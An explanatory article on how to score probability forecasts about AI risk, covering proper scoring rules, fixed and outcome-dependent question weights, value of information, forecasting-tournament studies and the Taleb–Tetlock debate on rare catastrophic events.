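# Scoring AI risk forecasts when some questions matter far more than others

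## What is a fair score for a forecast, and how can AI risk questions differ in importance?

A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that states how likely a forecaster thinks an event is. Weather services have long issued such forecasts, and people now make them about artificial intelligence, such as how well next year's models will do on a test or whether someone will use a model to build a weapon. Once the outcome is known, a formula can score the forecast, and a record of many scores helps others decide whose probabilities to trust. Most such records count every question equally, even though one list of AI questions can range from a test score to the deaths of thousands of people. Weighted scoring is meant to make the more important questions count for more, but it is hard to do this without giving forecasters a reason to state something other than what they believe.

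### From a question to a score

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest opened a survey on how AI would progress in 2025, and 421 people answered. One question asked whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a system that, before any safety measures, rated "High" on the company's scale of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The median forecast was 30%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

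Before anyone can grade that 30%, someone has to officially settle the answer, which is called resolving the question. A careful question specifies in advance how this will happen. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), which concerns an academic test called Humanity's Last Exam, names the web page that will supply the answer and the hour when the organisers will check it. The OpenAI question was harder to settle. OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, and AI Digest, in *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), expected the question to resolve as ambiguous, which would normally have left it without a score. Epoch AI later recorded a Yes because the model GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard of giving meaningful help to people with basic training.

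A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and what happened into a number. Some authors write scores as rewards and others as penalties. Written as penalties, so that lower is better, the two most common rules for a yes-or-no question are:

- Brier score = (x − o)², where x is the stated probability of Yes, and o is 1 if the answer was Yes and 0 if it was No.
- Log score = −ln(the probability given to what happened), where ln is the natural logarithm.

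With a recorded answer of Yes, the 30% forecast gets a Brier score of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and a log score of −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. Had the answer been No, it would have scored 0.09 and 0.36. Someone who says 50% to everything always gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives that Brier score as the baseline to beat. So the median respondent did worse on this question than someone who said 50%. That proves very little, because things with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, and scores become informative only over many questions.

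(Older Brier scores can look oddly high. The original version added up the squared errors for Yes and for No separately, so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave exactly twice the modern figure.)

The log and Brier scores treat confident mistakes differently. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of a large forecasting site, compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9% for an event that doesn't happen. The log penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9, while the Brier score barely changes, from 0.980 to 0.998. If a forecaster gives 0% to something that happens, the log penalty is infinite, while the Brier score is 1, its maximum.

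### What makes a score fair

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) described weather forecasters who found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He proposed the Brier score because he wanted a system that would not push them to state anything but their real opinion.

This property is now called propriety. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's real probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse one. The expected score is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), Gneiting and Raftery trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952.

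A few lines of algebra show that the Brier score qualifies. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of Yes is p but states x. With probability p the penalty is (1 − x)², and with probability 1 − p it is x². The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term, p(1 − p), comes from the event's uncertainty and doesn't depend on what the forecaster states. The other term is a square that is zero when x = p and positive otherwise, so only an honest forecast minimizes the expected penalty. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, work through a case with p = 0.6. Stating 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and stating 0.65 gives 0.2425. The difference, 0.0025, is the squared term, 0.05².

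The log score is also fair, because its expected value, −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), decreases until x reaches p and increases after that.

Now replace the square with the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, |x − o|. This absolute error looks like the more natural measure, and it is what many people would write down if asked to invent a score. Its expected value is

p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = p + (1 − 2p)x.

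The expected penalty is a straight line in x, so its lowest point is at one end. The line slopes upwards if p is below one half, which makes 0 the best forecast to state, and downwards if p is above one half, which makes 1 the best. In the example from Predd and colleagues, moving from an honest 0.6 to 0.65 cuts the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, and moving to 1 cuts it to 0.40. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) state the general result in *Properization* that the best report is always 0 or 1, switching at one half.

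Scoring by absolute error would work very badly for AI risk, because most of the frightening questions have probabilities well under one half. A forecaster who thinks a catastrophic attack has a 3% chance expects an absolute error of 0.058 from reporting 3% and 0.03 from reporting zero. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% also does best by reporting zero. Forecasters who respond to this incentive would all report zero on such questions, so the record would not show which dangers they consider remote and which they consider serious.

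Improper rules still get adopted by accident. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute changed the headline measure on ForecastBench, its running comparison of human and AI forecasters. The new measure, introduced by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, is the Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage. It is easier to read because always forecasting 50% gives a score of 50%. But a reader pointed out that on a single question the square root undoes the squaring and leaves absolute error, which is an improper score. The institute conceded the point and published an addendum explaining why the ranking on ForecastBench was unaffected. The square root is taken after averaging, so it does not change who has the lower average.

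*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a 2026 paper on an AI forecasting system, warns that averaging the index over two categories of question can produce a different ranking from averaging the Brier scores. Suppose one system has Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.25 in the two categories, and another has 0.12 in both. The second system has the better average Brier score (0.12 against 0.13), but the first has the better average index (70% against about 65%).

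A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their honest probabilities, but propriety doesn't determine how heavily each honest mistake should be penalized. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that the Brier score penalizes a small error equally wherever it falls on the scale, while the log score penalizes it more towards 0 and 1. Suppose one forecaster says 0.1% when the right probability is 1%, and another says 50.9% when it is 50%. Both are off by 0.9 percentage points, and the Brier score adds the same expected penalty for each. Under the log score, the added expected penalty is nearly ninety times as large for the first forecaster as for the second. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, add that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even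 with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to suit the application.

### Three questions and a plain average

Three invented questions make the problem concrete. All three ask about the same two-year period.

- The benchmark question: will any AI system score at least 90% on a certain hard test of scientific reasoning?
- The biology question: will a leading developer report that one of its models has crossed the company's threshold for help with biological weapons?
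- The attack question: will an attack carried out with substantial help from AI kill at least a thousand people?

The first two questions resemble real ones about Humanity's Last Exam and OpenAI, respectively. The attack question resembles one that *AIA Forecaster* quotes, about whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion.

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer all three. The benchmark and biology questions resolve Yes, and no attack happens.

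| Question | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's Brier score | Ben's forecast | Ben's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Yes | 80% | 0.0400 | 90% | 0.0100 |
| Biology | Yes | 60% | 0.1600 | 60% | 0.1600 |
| Attack | No | 1% | 0.0001 | 15% | 0.0225 |
| Plain average | | | 0.0667 | | 0.0642 |

Ben comes out ahead because he gained more by putting ten points more than Ana on the benchmark result than he lost by putting fourteen points more on a mass-casualty attack that did not happen. A health ministry would have little interest in the benchmark question in the first row, but the gap between 1% and 15% on the attack question in the last row might decide its budget. The outcome doesn't show that Ana was right about the attack, since a single No is compatible with either number. The problem is that a plain average gives an error on the benchmark question the same weight as an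 error of the same size on the attack question.

Forecasters' records usually give every question equal weight. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) aims to test AI systems on consequential events, and it averages the Brier score over all of them equally. ForecastBench mixes stock prices and temperature readings with world events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that questions drawn from databases and questions drawn from forecasting platforms each make up half of the overall score. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the benchmark's shortcomings, but its description of the scoring is easy to check. Metaculus gives some tournament questions a weight other than 1, usually because they overlap heavily with others in the same tournament, which is unrelated to the stakes.

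### Four meanings of "matters more"

Nearly everyone would agree that the attack question matters more than the benchmark question, but people can mean quite different things by "matters more."

They may mean that the whole question matters more, so any error about the attack, in either direction, is worse than an equal error about the benchmark. If the forecast is too low, hospitals are left unprepared. If it is too high, people spend money and use up political goodwill on a danger that was never large. The complaint about the table is then that the last row should have affected the result more than the first.

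People may also mean that one answer to a question matters more than the other. Missing a disaster seems worse than raising a false alarm, but the usual scoring rules penalize both equally. A forecaster who gives 10% to an attack that happens gets a Brier score of 0.81, and so does one who gives 90% to an attack that does not. MacKay notes that the Brier and log scores stay the same if one swaps "true" and "false", although anyone paying an earthquake forecaster would want to treat the two outcomes very differently. This complaint is about two kinds of error on a single question, so it would apply even if the attack question were the only one on the list.

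A question has contingent importance when it matters only if something else happens. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists, mostly with doctorates, for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. Their median answer was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI models reached certain capabilities. An official may have to decide what to do if a developer announces that its model has crossed the biological threshold. She needs to know how likely an attack is in that case. If the biology question resolves No, she never faces that decision, and the quality of the forecast hardly matters to her.

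Finally, errors can matter most near the probability at which someone would act. Suppose a government will restrict access to the most capable models if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 5%, its decision threshold. Ana's 1% and Ben's 15% lead to opposite policies, whereas 15% and 40% lead to the same one, even though the second pair is further apart. At the extreme, a score could depend only on which side of the threshold the forecast fell. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes such a rule. It is proper but not strictly proper because, with the threshold at 5%, it gives forecasts of 6% and 60% the same score.

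The attack question can matter in all four ways at once, which is probably why people arguing about weighting switch so easily from one meaning of importance to another. Each meaning calls for a different treatment.

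## Can an important question simply count for more, and how much more?

The obvious way to make the attack question matter more is to multiply its score by a bigger number. Suppose the organisers give it a weight of 10 and leave the benchmark and biology questions at 1. Ana's total penalty is then 0.04 + 0.16 + 10 × 0.0001 = 0.201, and Ben's is 0.01 + 0.16 + 10 × 0.0225 = 0.395. Ana now wins, as she would with any weight above about 1.34. The next question is whether Ana and Ben would have given different answers if they had seen the weights beforehand.

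### Why fixed weights are safe

They would not, as long as the weights are positive and the organisers fix them in advance. Suppose there are n questions. On question i, a forecaster believes the probability is pᵢ and states xᵢ, the outcome is oᵢ, and the weight is wᵢ. If S is a proper scoring rule, the total penalty is

w₁S(x₁, o₁) + w₂S(x₂, o₂) + … + wₙS(xₙ, oₙ).

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and a fixed weight can be taken outside the expectation. The expected total is therefore

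w₁E[S(x₁, o₁)] + w₂E[S(x₂, o₂)] + … + wₙE[S(xₙ, oₙ)].

Each stated probability appears in only one term, so the forecaster can minimize the total by minimizing each term separately. Multiplying a term by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum. Since S is proper, xᵢ = pᵢ minimizes each term, and if S is strictly proper, no other value does. For the Brier score, the expected total is the sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ)² plus a part that the forecaster can't influence.

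The proof doesn't require the questions to be independent. The biology and attack questions may well resolve Yes together, but the expected value of a sum is still the sum of the expected values.

The proof requires a constant weight. If organisers choose weights in hindsight, the weight can vary with the outcome, so it can't be taken outside the expectation. The proof also fails if the weight depends on the forecast. Suppose organisers think a question matters more when forecasters consider it more dangerous, so they set each person's weight equal to the probability that person states. Everyone's best answer is then 0%, because a weight of zero removes the penalty. Finally, the proof assumes that forecasters want the best expected total, but someone trying to win a prize for coming first may not.

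Fixed weights do not change what an honest forecaster reports, given what she already believes. Raising the weight on the attack question from 1 to 1,000 gives Ana no reason to move from 1% to 2%, or to 0.5%. An organiser therefore can't use a heavy weight to make forecasters more cautious about catastrophe. The weights do change who ranks first and how much work forecasters put into each question.

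### Where the hours go

Take a forecaster whose expected excess penalty on a question, beyond what the event's own uncertainty makes unavoidable, is a/h after h hours of work. (The squared error of an average of h independent observations shrinks in this way.) Each hour costs her c, measured in points of score. With a weight of w, she wants to minimize

wa/h + ch.

The derivative is −wa/h² + c, which is zero when h = √(wa/c). If a = 0.04 and c = 0.01, she spends 2 hours on a question with weight 1 and 20 hours on one with weight 100. Multiplying the weight by 100 therefore multiplies her hours by 10 and, under this model, cuts the error to a tenth. The exponent depends on how quickly error falls with more work. If error fell as a/√h, the same increase in weight would multiply her hours by about 22.

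Many forecasters have a fixed amount of time instead of a price per hour, and they do best by dividing it in proportion to √(wa). With twelve hours and three equally tractable questions, each with a weight of 1, each question gets four hours. If one question's weight rises to 100, it gets ten hours and the others get one each. Its error falls by a factor of 2.5, but the error on each of the others quadruples, which matters if anyone uses those forecasts.

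Economists have written a small literature on which scoring rule gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to do the work. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) study a forecaster who starts with a known prior probability and chooses whether to do some research. They write scores as rewards and keep them between 0 and 1, because otherwise an organiser could strengthen the incentive without limit by multiplying every score. They then look for the proper rule under which doing the research raises the forecaster's expected score the most.

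Under the best rule, all that matters about a forecast is which side of the prior it falls on. The forecaster's expected reward, plotted against her belief, forms a V with its point at the prior. For an attack with a prior of 1%, a forecast above 1% could earn 1 point if the attack happens and nothing if it doesn't. A forecast at or below 1% would then earn 1/99 of a point if there is no attack and nothing if there is one. A forecaster who still believes 1% after thinking about it expects the same reward either way, so all the extra reward comes from learning something.

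Suppose the research has a 20% chance of raising the probability to 5% and an 80% chance of lowering it to zero. It then adds about 0.0081 to the expected reward under the V-shaped rule, but only about a twentieth as much under the Brier score, where it adds 0.0004, the variance of the updated probability. Li and colleagues prove that the gap can be far larger, with an incentive as small as c² under the Brier score when the best rule offers c.

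Question weights are applied to a Brier score that already rewards research on some questions far more than on others. If research on the benchmark question would move a forecaster from 50% to either 80% or 20%, it improves her expected Brier score by 0.09, which is 225 times the gain from the attack research. Even if an organiser gives the attack question a weight of 10, forecasters still gain over twenty times as much from studying the benchmark.

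The V-shaped rule also has drawbacks for rare events. It gives 2% and 60% the same score, although Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule fixes this with almost no loss. It also requires the organiser to know the prior. They show that misjudging the prior by ε reduces the incentive by at most 3ε, which is reassuring for ordinary questions. With a prior of 1%, though, an error of one percentage point could reduce the incentive by up to 0.03 under that bound, which is more than the whole incentive of 0.0081. If the organiser doesn't know the prior, the Brier score is within a constant factor of the best that any rule can guarantee.

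Adding up separate scores for several questions can produce an incentive smaller than the best possible one by a factor proportional to the number of questions. Li and colleagues propose scoring the forecaster only on the question where she expects to do best, judging by her own forecasts. This always achieves at least an eighth of the best possible incentive. It suits their example of students grading each other's work, where the teacher mainly wants the students to read carefully. It doesn't suit a ministry that needs a good forecast on the attack question, because forecasters could earn their reward on the benchmark question instead. Their model also treats effort as one decision covering all the questions, whereas *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) lets forecasters choose which tasks to work on. According to the same paper, capping a total score can make it improper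 even when every score in the sum is proper.

### What a forecast is worth to someone who has to decide

A better forecast only helps if it might change what someone does, so the stakes alone shouldn't determine a question's weight. For example, a question about a thousand deaths shouldn't automatically get a thousand times the weight of a question about one.

Suppose an official can take a precaution that costs 2 and completely prevents a harm of 100. She should act if the probability of the harm is above 2/100, so her decision threshold is 2%. Her prior is 1%, so she doesn't act, and her expected loss is 1.

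A forecaster now offers to do the research described above. There is a 0.2 chance that the probability rises to 5%, in which case the official acts and loses 2 instead of an expected 5. There is a 0.8 chance that it falls to zero, and she does nothing, as before. Her expected loss is now 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the forecast is worth 0.6 to her. Decision theorists call this the value of information, which is how much better someone expects to do by deciding after learning something rather than before.

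A second forecaster offers research that is equally likely to move the probability to 1.5% or to 0.5%. Both numbers are below 2%, so the official does nothing either way. This forecast is therefore worth nothing to her, even though the stakes are the same and it may be very well researched.

The second forecast could still be worth something to someone else. An official for whom the same precaution costs 0.7 would already act at 1%. If the probability turned out to be 0.5%, she could save the money and accept an expected loss of 0.5. The second forecast is worth 0.1 to her. A question therefore has no single correct weight until the organiser says whose decision it is meant to serve.

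These values can be turned into weights. The organiser wants the forecaster to do the research whenever it is worth more than it costs. Under the Brier score, the research worth 0.6 improves the forecaster's expected score by only 0.0004, so a weight of 0.6/0.0004 = 1,500 makes her expected gain equal to the official's. If research on a 50% question was also worth 0.6 but improved the expected score by 0.09, the weight would be under 7. The organiser has to guess in advance what research might find, so these weights will be rough. The examples still show that weights for rare, serious events may need to be hundreds of times larger than weights for ordinary questions, and that high stakes alone don't justify such large weights.

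### Measuring how informative a question is

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, is the most detailed attempt to measure the value of questions about AI risk. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 specialists and 3 superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which earlier events would change that estimate a lot. A writing team turned the answers into 75 questions that could be resolved.

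Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question, then about twenty minutes on each question on a shortlist. They gave the probability that the earlier event would happen and the probability of extinction if it did. The researchers used these to calculate how much a forecaster's expected log score on the extinction question would improve from learning whether the earlier event happens. They reported this as a percentage of the largest possible improvement, which would come from learning whether extinction happens.

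One respondent, for example, put extinction at 0.1% and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from using their money, voting or moving freely. If that happened, the respondent would raise the probability of extinction to 10%. The expected log score on the extinction question is about 0.0079 before learning the answer to the 2030 question and about 0.0059 afterwards, so the 2030 question scores 25% of the maximum.

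The researchers compared their questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of their 13 fully rated questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. Questions written to shed light on extinction should do better than popular ones that were not chosen for that purpose, but the gap was still large. The popular questions about AI making films and language models playing chess scored 0.00%.

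The figures for individual questions are too unreliable to use as weights. The question about money, voting and movement ranked first on the 2030 list with an average of 3.55%, but without the respondent mentioned above, the average would be about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions in the main survey.

They also surveyed 11 specialists who were much more worried about AI and put the probability of extinction at about 17% on average, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. Each specialist answered only some of the questions. The two groups disagreed sharply about which questions were informative.

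| Question | Superforecasters | Worried specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems deny many people money, votes or movement (by 2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive, power-seeking AI (by 2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI matches human intelligence (by 2040) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| No general AI system passes tests of being safely aligned (by 2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Weights based on the superforecasters' averages would make the first question count almost ten times as much as the last, while the specialists' averages would make the last count almost twelve times as much as the first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the same split. The worried group learned most from questions about alignment research, and the sceptics learned most from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful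 AI. An organiser who uses such weights has to choose whose beliefs to base them on, and that choice may determine who wins.

The study calls its measure "value of information", but it measures how far beliefs are expected to move, whether or not any decision changes. The forecast that could only move the official from 1% to 1.5% or 0.5% was worthless to her because her threshold was 2%, yet it would score 2.4% of the maximum and rank third among the 23 questions the superforecasters rated. Measuring belief shifts is a sensible way to find promising questions when nobody has specified a decision, but it is a poor substitute for measuring decision value once somebody has.

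### The weights Metaculus uses

In September 2024 Metaculus explained why overlapping questions should get less weight, using an example about mpox, a viral disease. It had asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a certain strain. If the virus spreads, many answers will be Yes, and if it is contained, most will be No. Counting these as 15 separate tests of skill would give far too much credit for one good guess.

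For its tournament for AI forecasting systems, the site proposed giving a question a weight of 1 the first time it was asked, 1/2 the second time, 1/3 the third, and so on. In a group of N logically related questions, each would get a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three related questions would get 0.5 each and count as 1.5 questions in total, while 64 would count as about six. Where questions were merely similar, the staff used their judgement. About 60% of the questions had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

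Applying these weights to forecasts already made moved one system from 13th place to 6th, largely because its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as one and a half. Another system dropped from 18th to 36th. The site planned to assign weights at launch in the next tournament. It generally advised committing to a scoring method before collecting any data, because afterwards you can usually find one that favours the result you prefer.

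Adjusting for overlap can lower a question's weight while adjusting for importance raises it. Suppose a tournament asks whether each of five developers will report that a model has crossed its threshold for help with biological weapons. The questions are closely related, so the formula would cut the weight of each to about 0.43. They are also among the most important on the list, so an organiser might multiply each weight by 10. Doing both gives each question a weight of 4.3, and because that weight is fixed, forecasters still have an incentive to report their true probabilities.

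Importance weights cause trouble when someone uses them to judge whether one forecaster is really better than another. Metaculus treats the sum of the weights as the number of questions in its significance test. That makes sense when a weight of 0.5 means "half as much evidence as an independent question". If a weight of 100 means "a hundred times as important", the same test would count one attack question as a hundred independent questions and report far too much confidence. Important questions don't provide more evidence of skill, and unequal weights make a total score noisier.

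### Does accuracy on yes-or-no questions help with extreme losses?

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, makes a more basic objection. Giving a yes-or-no question a large weight still rewards only accuracy about yes or no, while the harm from an attack or a pandemic can be almost any size. Taleb drew this distinction in a 1997 book on options trading and later wrote about it with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) argues that most real exposures have varying payoffs, which yes-or-no bets capture badly.

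Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, illustrates this with a trader who thinks the market will probably go up but has bet on it going down. The belief and the bet are consistent, because a small chance of a very large fall can outweigh a large chance of a small rise. Grading him on the direction of the market would show little about whether he made money.

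Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the general formula. Let X be the number of deaths, K the threshold in the question and P(X > K) the probability of exceeding it. The expected deaths from events above the threshold are

K × P(X > K) + the integral of P(X > x) from K upwards.

The first part is the probability multiplied by the threshold. The second comes from outcomes worse than the threshold, and a yes-or-no forecast doesn't include it.

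For the attack question, K is 1,000 and the probability is 1%, so the first part is 10 expected deaths. How much the second part adds depends on how quickly larger attacks become rarer. A common model for extreme events is a power law, where P(X > x) falls in proportion to x^(−α). If α is above 1, the total is α/(α − 1) times the first part, which is 15 expected deaths for α = 3 and 30 for α = 1.5. If α is 1 or less, the total is infinite. Taleb and colleagues put α for pandemics well below 1. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, but even with a ceiling of 8 billion, α = 0.5 gives about 57,000 expected deaths. A forecast of 1% could be exactly right in all these cases.

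The probability and the expected loss can even move in opposite directions. Suppose attacks above the threshold become slightly rarer, so the probability falls from 1% to 0.8%, but their size becomes much more variable, so α falls from 3 to 1.5. A good forecaster would lower her probability even though expected deaths rise from 15 to 24.

One response is to ask separate questions about the probability of a thousand deaths, a hundred thousand, ten million and so on, and to give each question its own fixed weight. The integral in the formula is itself a kind of weighted sum of such probabilities. Taleb objects that matching it exactly would take infinitely many bets. A rough match might be good enough for planning, but the probabilities of the highest death tolls would be tiny and hard to check. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes Taleb and Tetlock's remark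 that nobody had worked out how to run a tournament that tests probabilities below 1%, and that it would take longer than anyone's lifetime.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments were never meant to do this. The US intelligence community sponsored the tournaments to improve analysts' judgements about events in the near future, and question writers aimed for events with a probability between 10% and 90%. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the winning programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers accept that methods for improving forecasts will probably help less as events get rarer, and say that nobody knows at what point they stop helping. For extreme risks, they would ask forecasters for full probability distributions and score them with a rule suited to the decision maker.

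They also argue that people who warn about extreme risks need probabilities. Taleb himself accepts that some warnings are frivolous, and separating these from the serious ones requires judging how likely each is, even if nobody writes the number down. Tetlock and colleagues estimate from their tournaments that, to catch half of the real threats, ordinary forecasters would raise false alarms in about 31% of the harmless cases and superforecasters in about 16%. Policymakers have to decide how many false alarms to accept, but better forecasters let them catch the same share of threats with fewer false alarms.

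Taleb and colleagues were not persuaded. Tetlock and Taleb even disagree about their joint 2013 paper, which Tetlock reads as calling the approaches complementary and Taleb reads as saying the opposite. Taleb's side asks for proof that better probabilities help anyone, and doubts that refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a practical difference. Tetlock's side asks what a prudent president would have done in autumn 2019 if briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

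The official's calculation shows why each side finds its own example convincing. Moving a forecast from 15% to 17% helps only someone whose decision threshold lies between those numbers, and there may be no such person. Moving it from 1% to 10% crosses the threshold of anyone who would act at 2%, 5% or 8%.

The expected loss is the probability of an event above the threshold multiplied by the average size of such events, so an error in either carries through to the result. Taleb is therefore right that the probability alone doesn't determine the expected loss, but he and his colleagues go too far when they say that skill at predicting it provides no information about that loss. His argument does rule out using the threshold as the size of the harm. If the official's figure of 100 stood for an attack that only just reached a thousand deaths, and α is 1.5, the average attack above the threshold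 is three times as bad. Her harm should then be 300, and her decision threshold falls from 2% to about 0.7%. The forecast that could only move her from 1% to 1.5% or 0.5% was worth nothing before, but is now worth 0.25, because at 0.5% she would cancel a precaution that she would otherwise take.

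## Why do weights that depend on the outcome reward dishonest forecasts?

A fixed weight of 10 on the attack question multiplies a forecaster's penalty by 10 whether or not an attack happens. An organiser who mainly worries about missed attacks might prefer to apply the weight only if an attack happens. Forecasters could then improve their expected score by overstating the probability of an attack, and the amount they should overstate it by to get the best expected score is easy to calculate.

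### How much it pays to exaggerate

Suppose the organiser multiplies the penalty by w₁ if the event happens and by w₀ if it doesn't. A forecaster believes the probability is p and states x. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is

w₁p(1 − x)² + w₀(1 − p)x².

The derivative with respect to x is −2w₁p(1 − x) + 2w₀(1 − p)x, which is zero when

x = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

The best report is p if the two weights are equal, because they cancel, or if p is exactly 0 or 1. Otherwise, the forecaster does best by multiplying her real odds by w₁/w₀. With p = 1%, w₁ = 10 and w₀ = 1, the best report is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.99), or about 9.2%.

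The formula holds for every strictly proper rule, including the log score, because the weights and the forecaster's probabilities enter the expected penalty only as the products w₁p and w₀(1 − p). Someone who believes an attack has a 1% chance and faces a tenfold weight on attacks therefore has the same expected penalty, apart from a constant factor, as someone who believes the chance is 9.2% and faces no weights. Under a strictly proper rule, both minimize their expected penalty by reporting 9.2%.

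| Real probability | Best report, tenfold weight on Yes | Best report, hundredfold weight on Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| 5% | 34.5% | 84.0% |
| 15% | 63.8% | 94.6% |

Outcome-dependent weights can favor the worse forecaster even when everyone forecasts honestly. Suppose there are many questions like the attack question, each with a real probability of 1%. Ana sincerely forecasts 1% every time, and Ben sincerely forecasts 15%. If a question has a weight of 10 when an attack happens and 1 when it doesn't, Ana's average penalty is 0.0981 and Ben's is 0.0945, so Ben wins even though Ana's forecasts are exactly right. If the weight were 10 regardless of the outcome, Ana would average 0.099 and Ben 0.295.

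An organiser can't reliably undo the exaggeration afterwards by dividing everyone's odds by ten, because the organiser can't tell who exaggerated. The division turns 9.2% back into 1%, but it also turns an honest 1% into 0.1%. It is better to change the rule itself. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, under mild technical conditions, an organiser can modify any improper rule so that honesty becomes optimal. Some proper rules also penalise a missed disaster more than a false alarm.

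### The general theorem

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proved the result for forecasts of quantities, such as rainfall or a number of deaths, where the forecaster spreads her probability over many possible values. Suppose she gives the value y a probability density of g(y), and the organiser multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the value that occurs. Her expected penalty is lowest if she reports

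f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫w(z)g(z)dz.

She multiplies each probability by its weight and rescales the results to add up to 1. The yes-or-no formula is the same calculation with only two possible values. The weighted score is improper unless the weight is constant.

When the outcome can take more than two values, the distortion can change the shape of a forecast as well as its level. Suppose a forecaster gives 99% to fewer than 1,000 deaths from AI-assisted attacks, 0.9% to between 1,000 and 100,000, and 0.1% to more than that. The organiser sets weights of 1, 10 and 1,000 to reflect the stakes. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.99, 0.09 and 1, so her best report is about 48%, 4% and 48%. She thinks the middle range is nine times as likely as the worst one, but she reports it as less than a tenth as likely.

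### The forecaster's dilemma

If w₀ is zero, anyone who thinks the event is possible at all does best by reporting 100%. Few organisers would announce such a rule, but people apply it informally whenever they wait for a disaster and then ask who predicted it.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) gives examples from finance and seismology. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, journalists credited the economists who had predicted it with superior foresight. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. The supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. A forecaster who expects to be judged only after a disaster has a reason to always predict calamity, because her false alarms will go unnoticed, while an honest low probability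 will make her look incompetent if the rare event happens.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases to show how far this can mislead. In each, they drew a signal and then a value scattered around it. The signal accounted for only a third of the variation in the values. The "perfect" forecaster knows the signal and how values scatter around it. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of values. The "extremist" knows the signal but always adds 2.5 to it, or 2.5 times the standard deviation of the values.

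| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% | Log score, all cases | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is the best forecaster in the 5% of cases with the highest values, even though he is by far the worst over all cases. Values in that group average about 2.1, but the signals behind them average about 0.7, because extreme values are mostly due to chance. The perfect forecaster's forecasts for these cases are therefore about 1.4 too low on average, while the extremist's are about 1.1 too high.

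The reversal depends on outcomes being hard to predict. When the signal was strong enough, the perfect forecaster ranked first even on the extreme cases. Mass-casualty attacks using AI are probably much closer to the hard-to-predict end, so the reversal could still affect forecasts of them.

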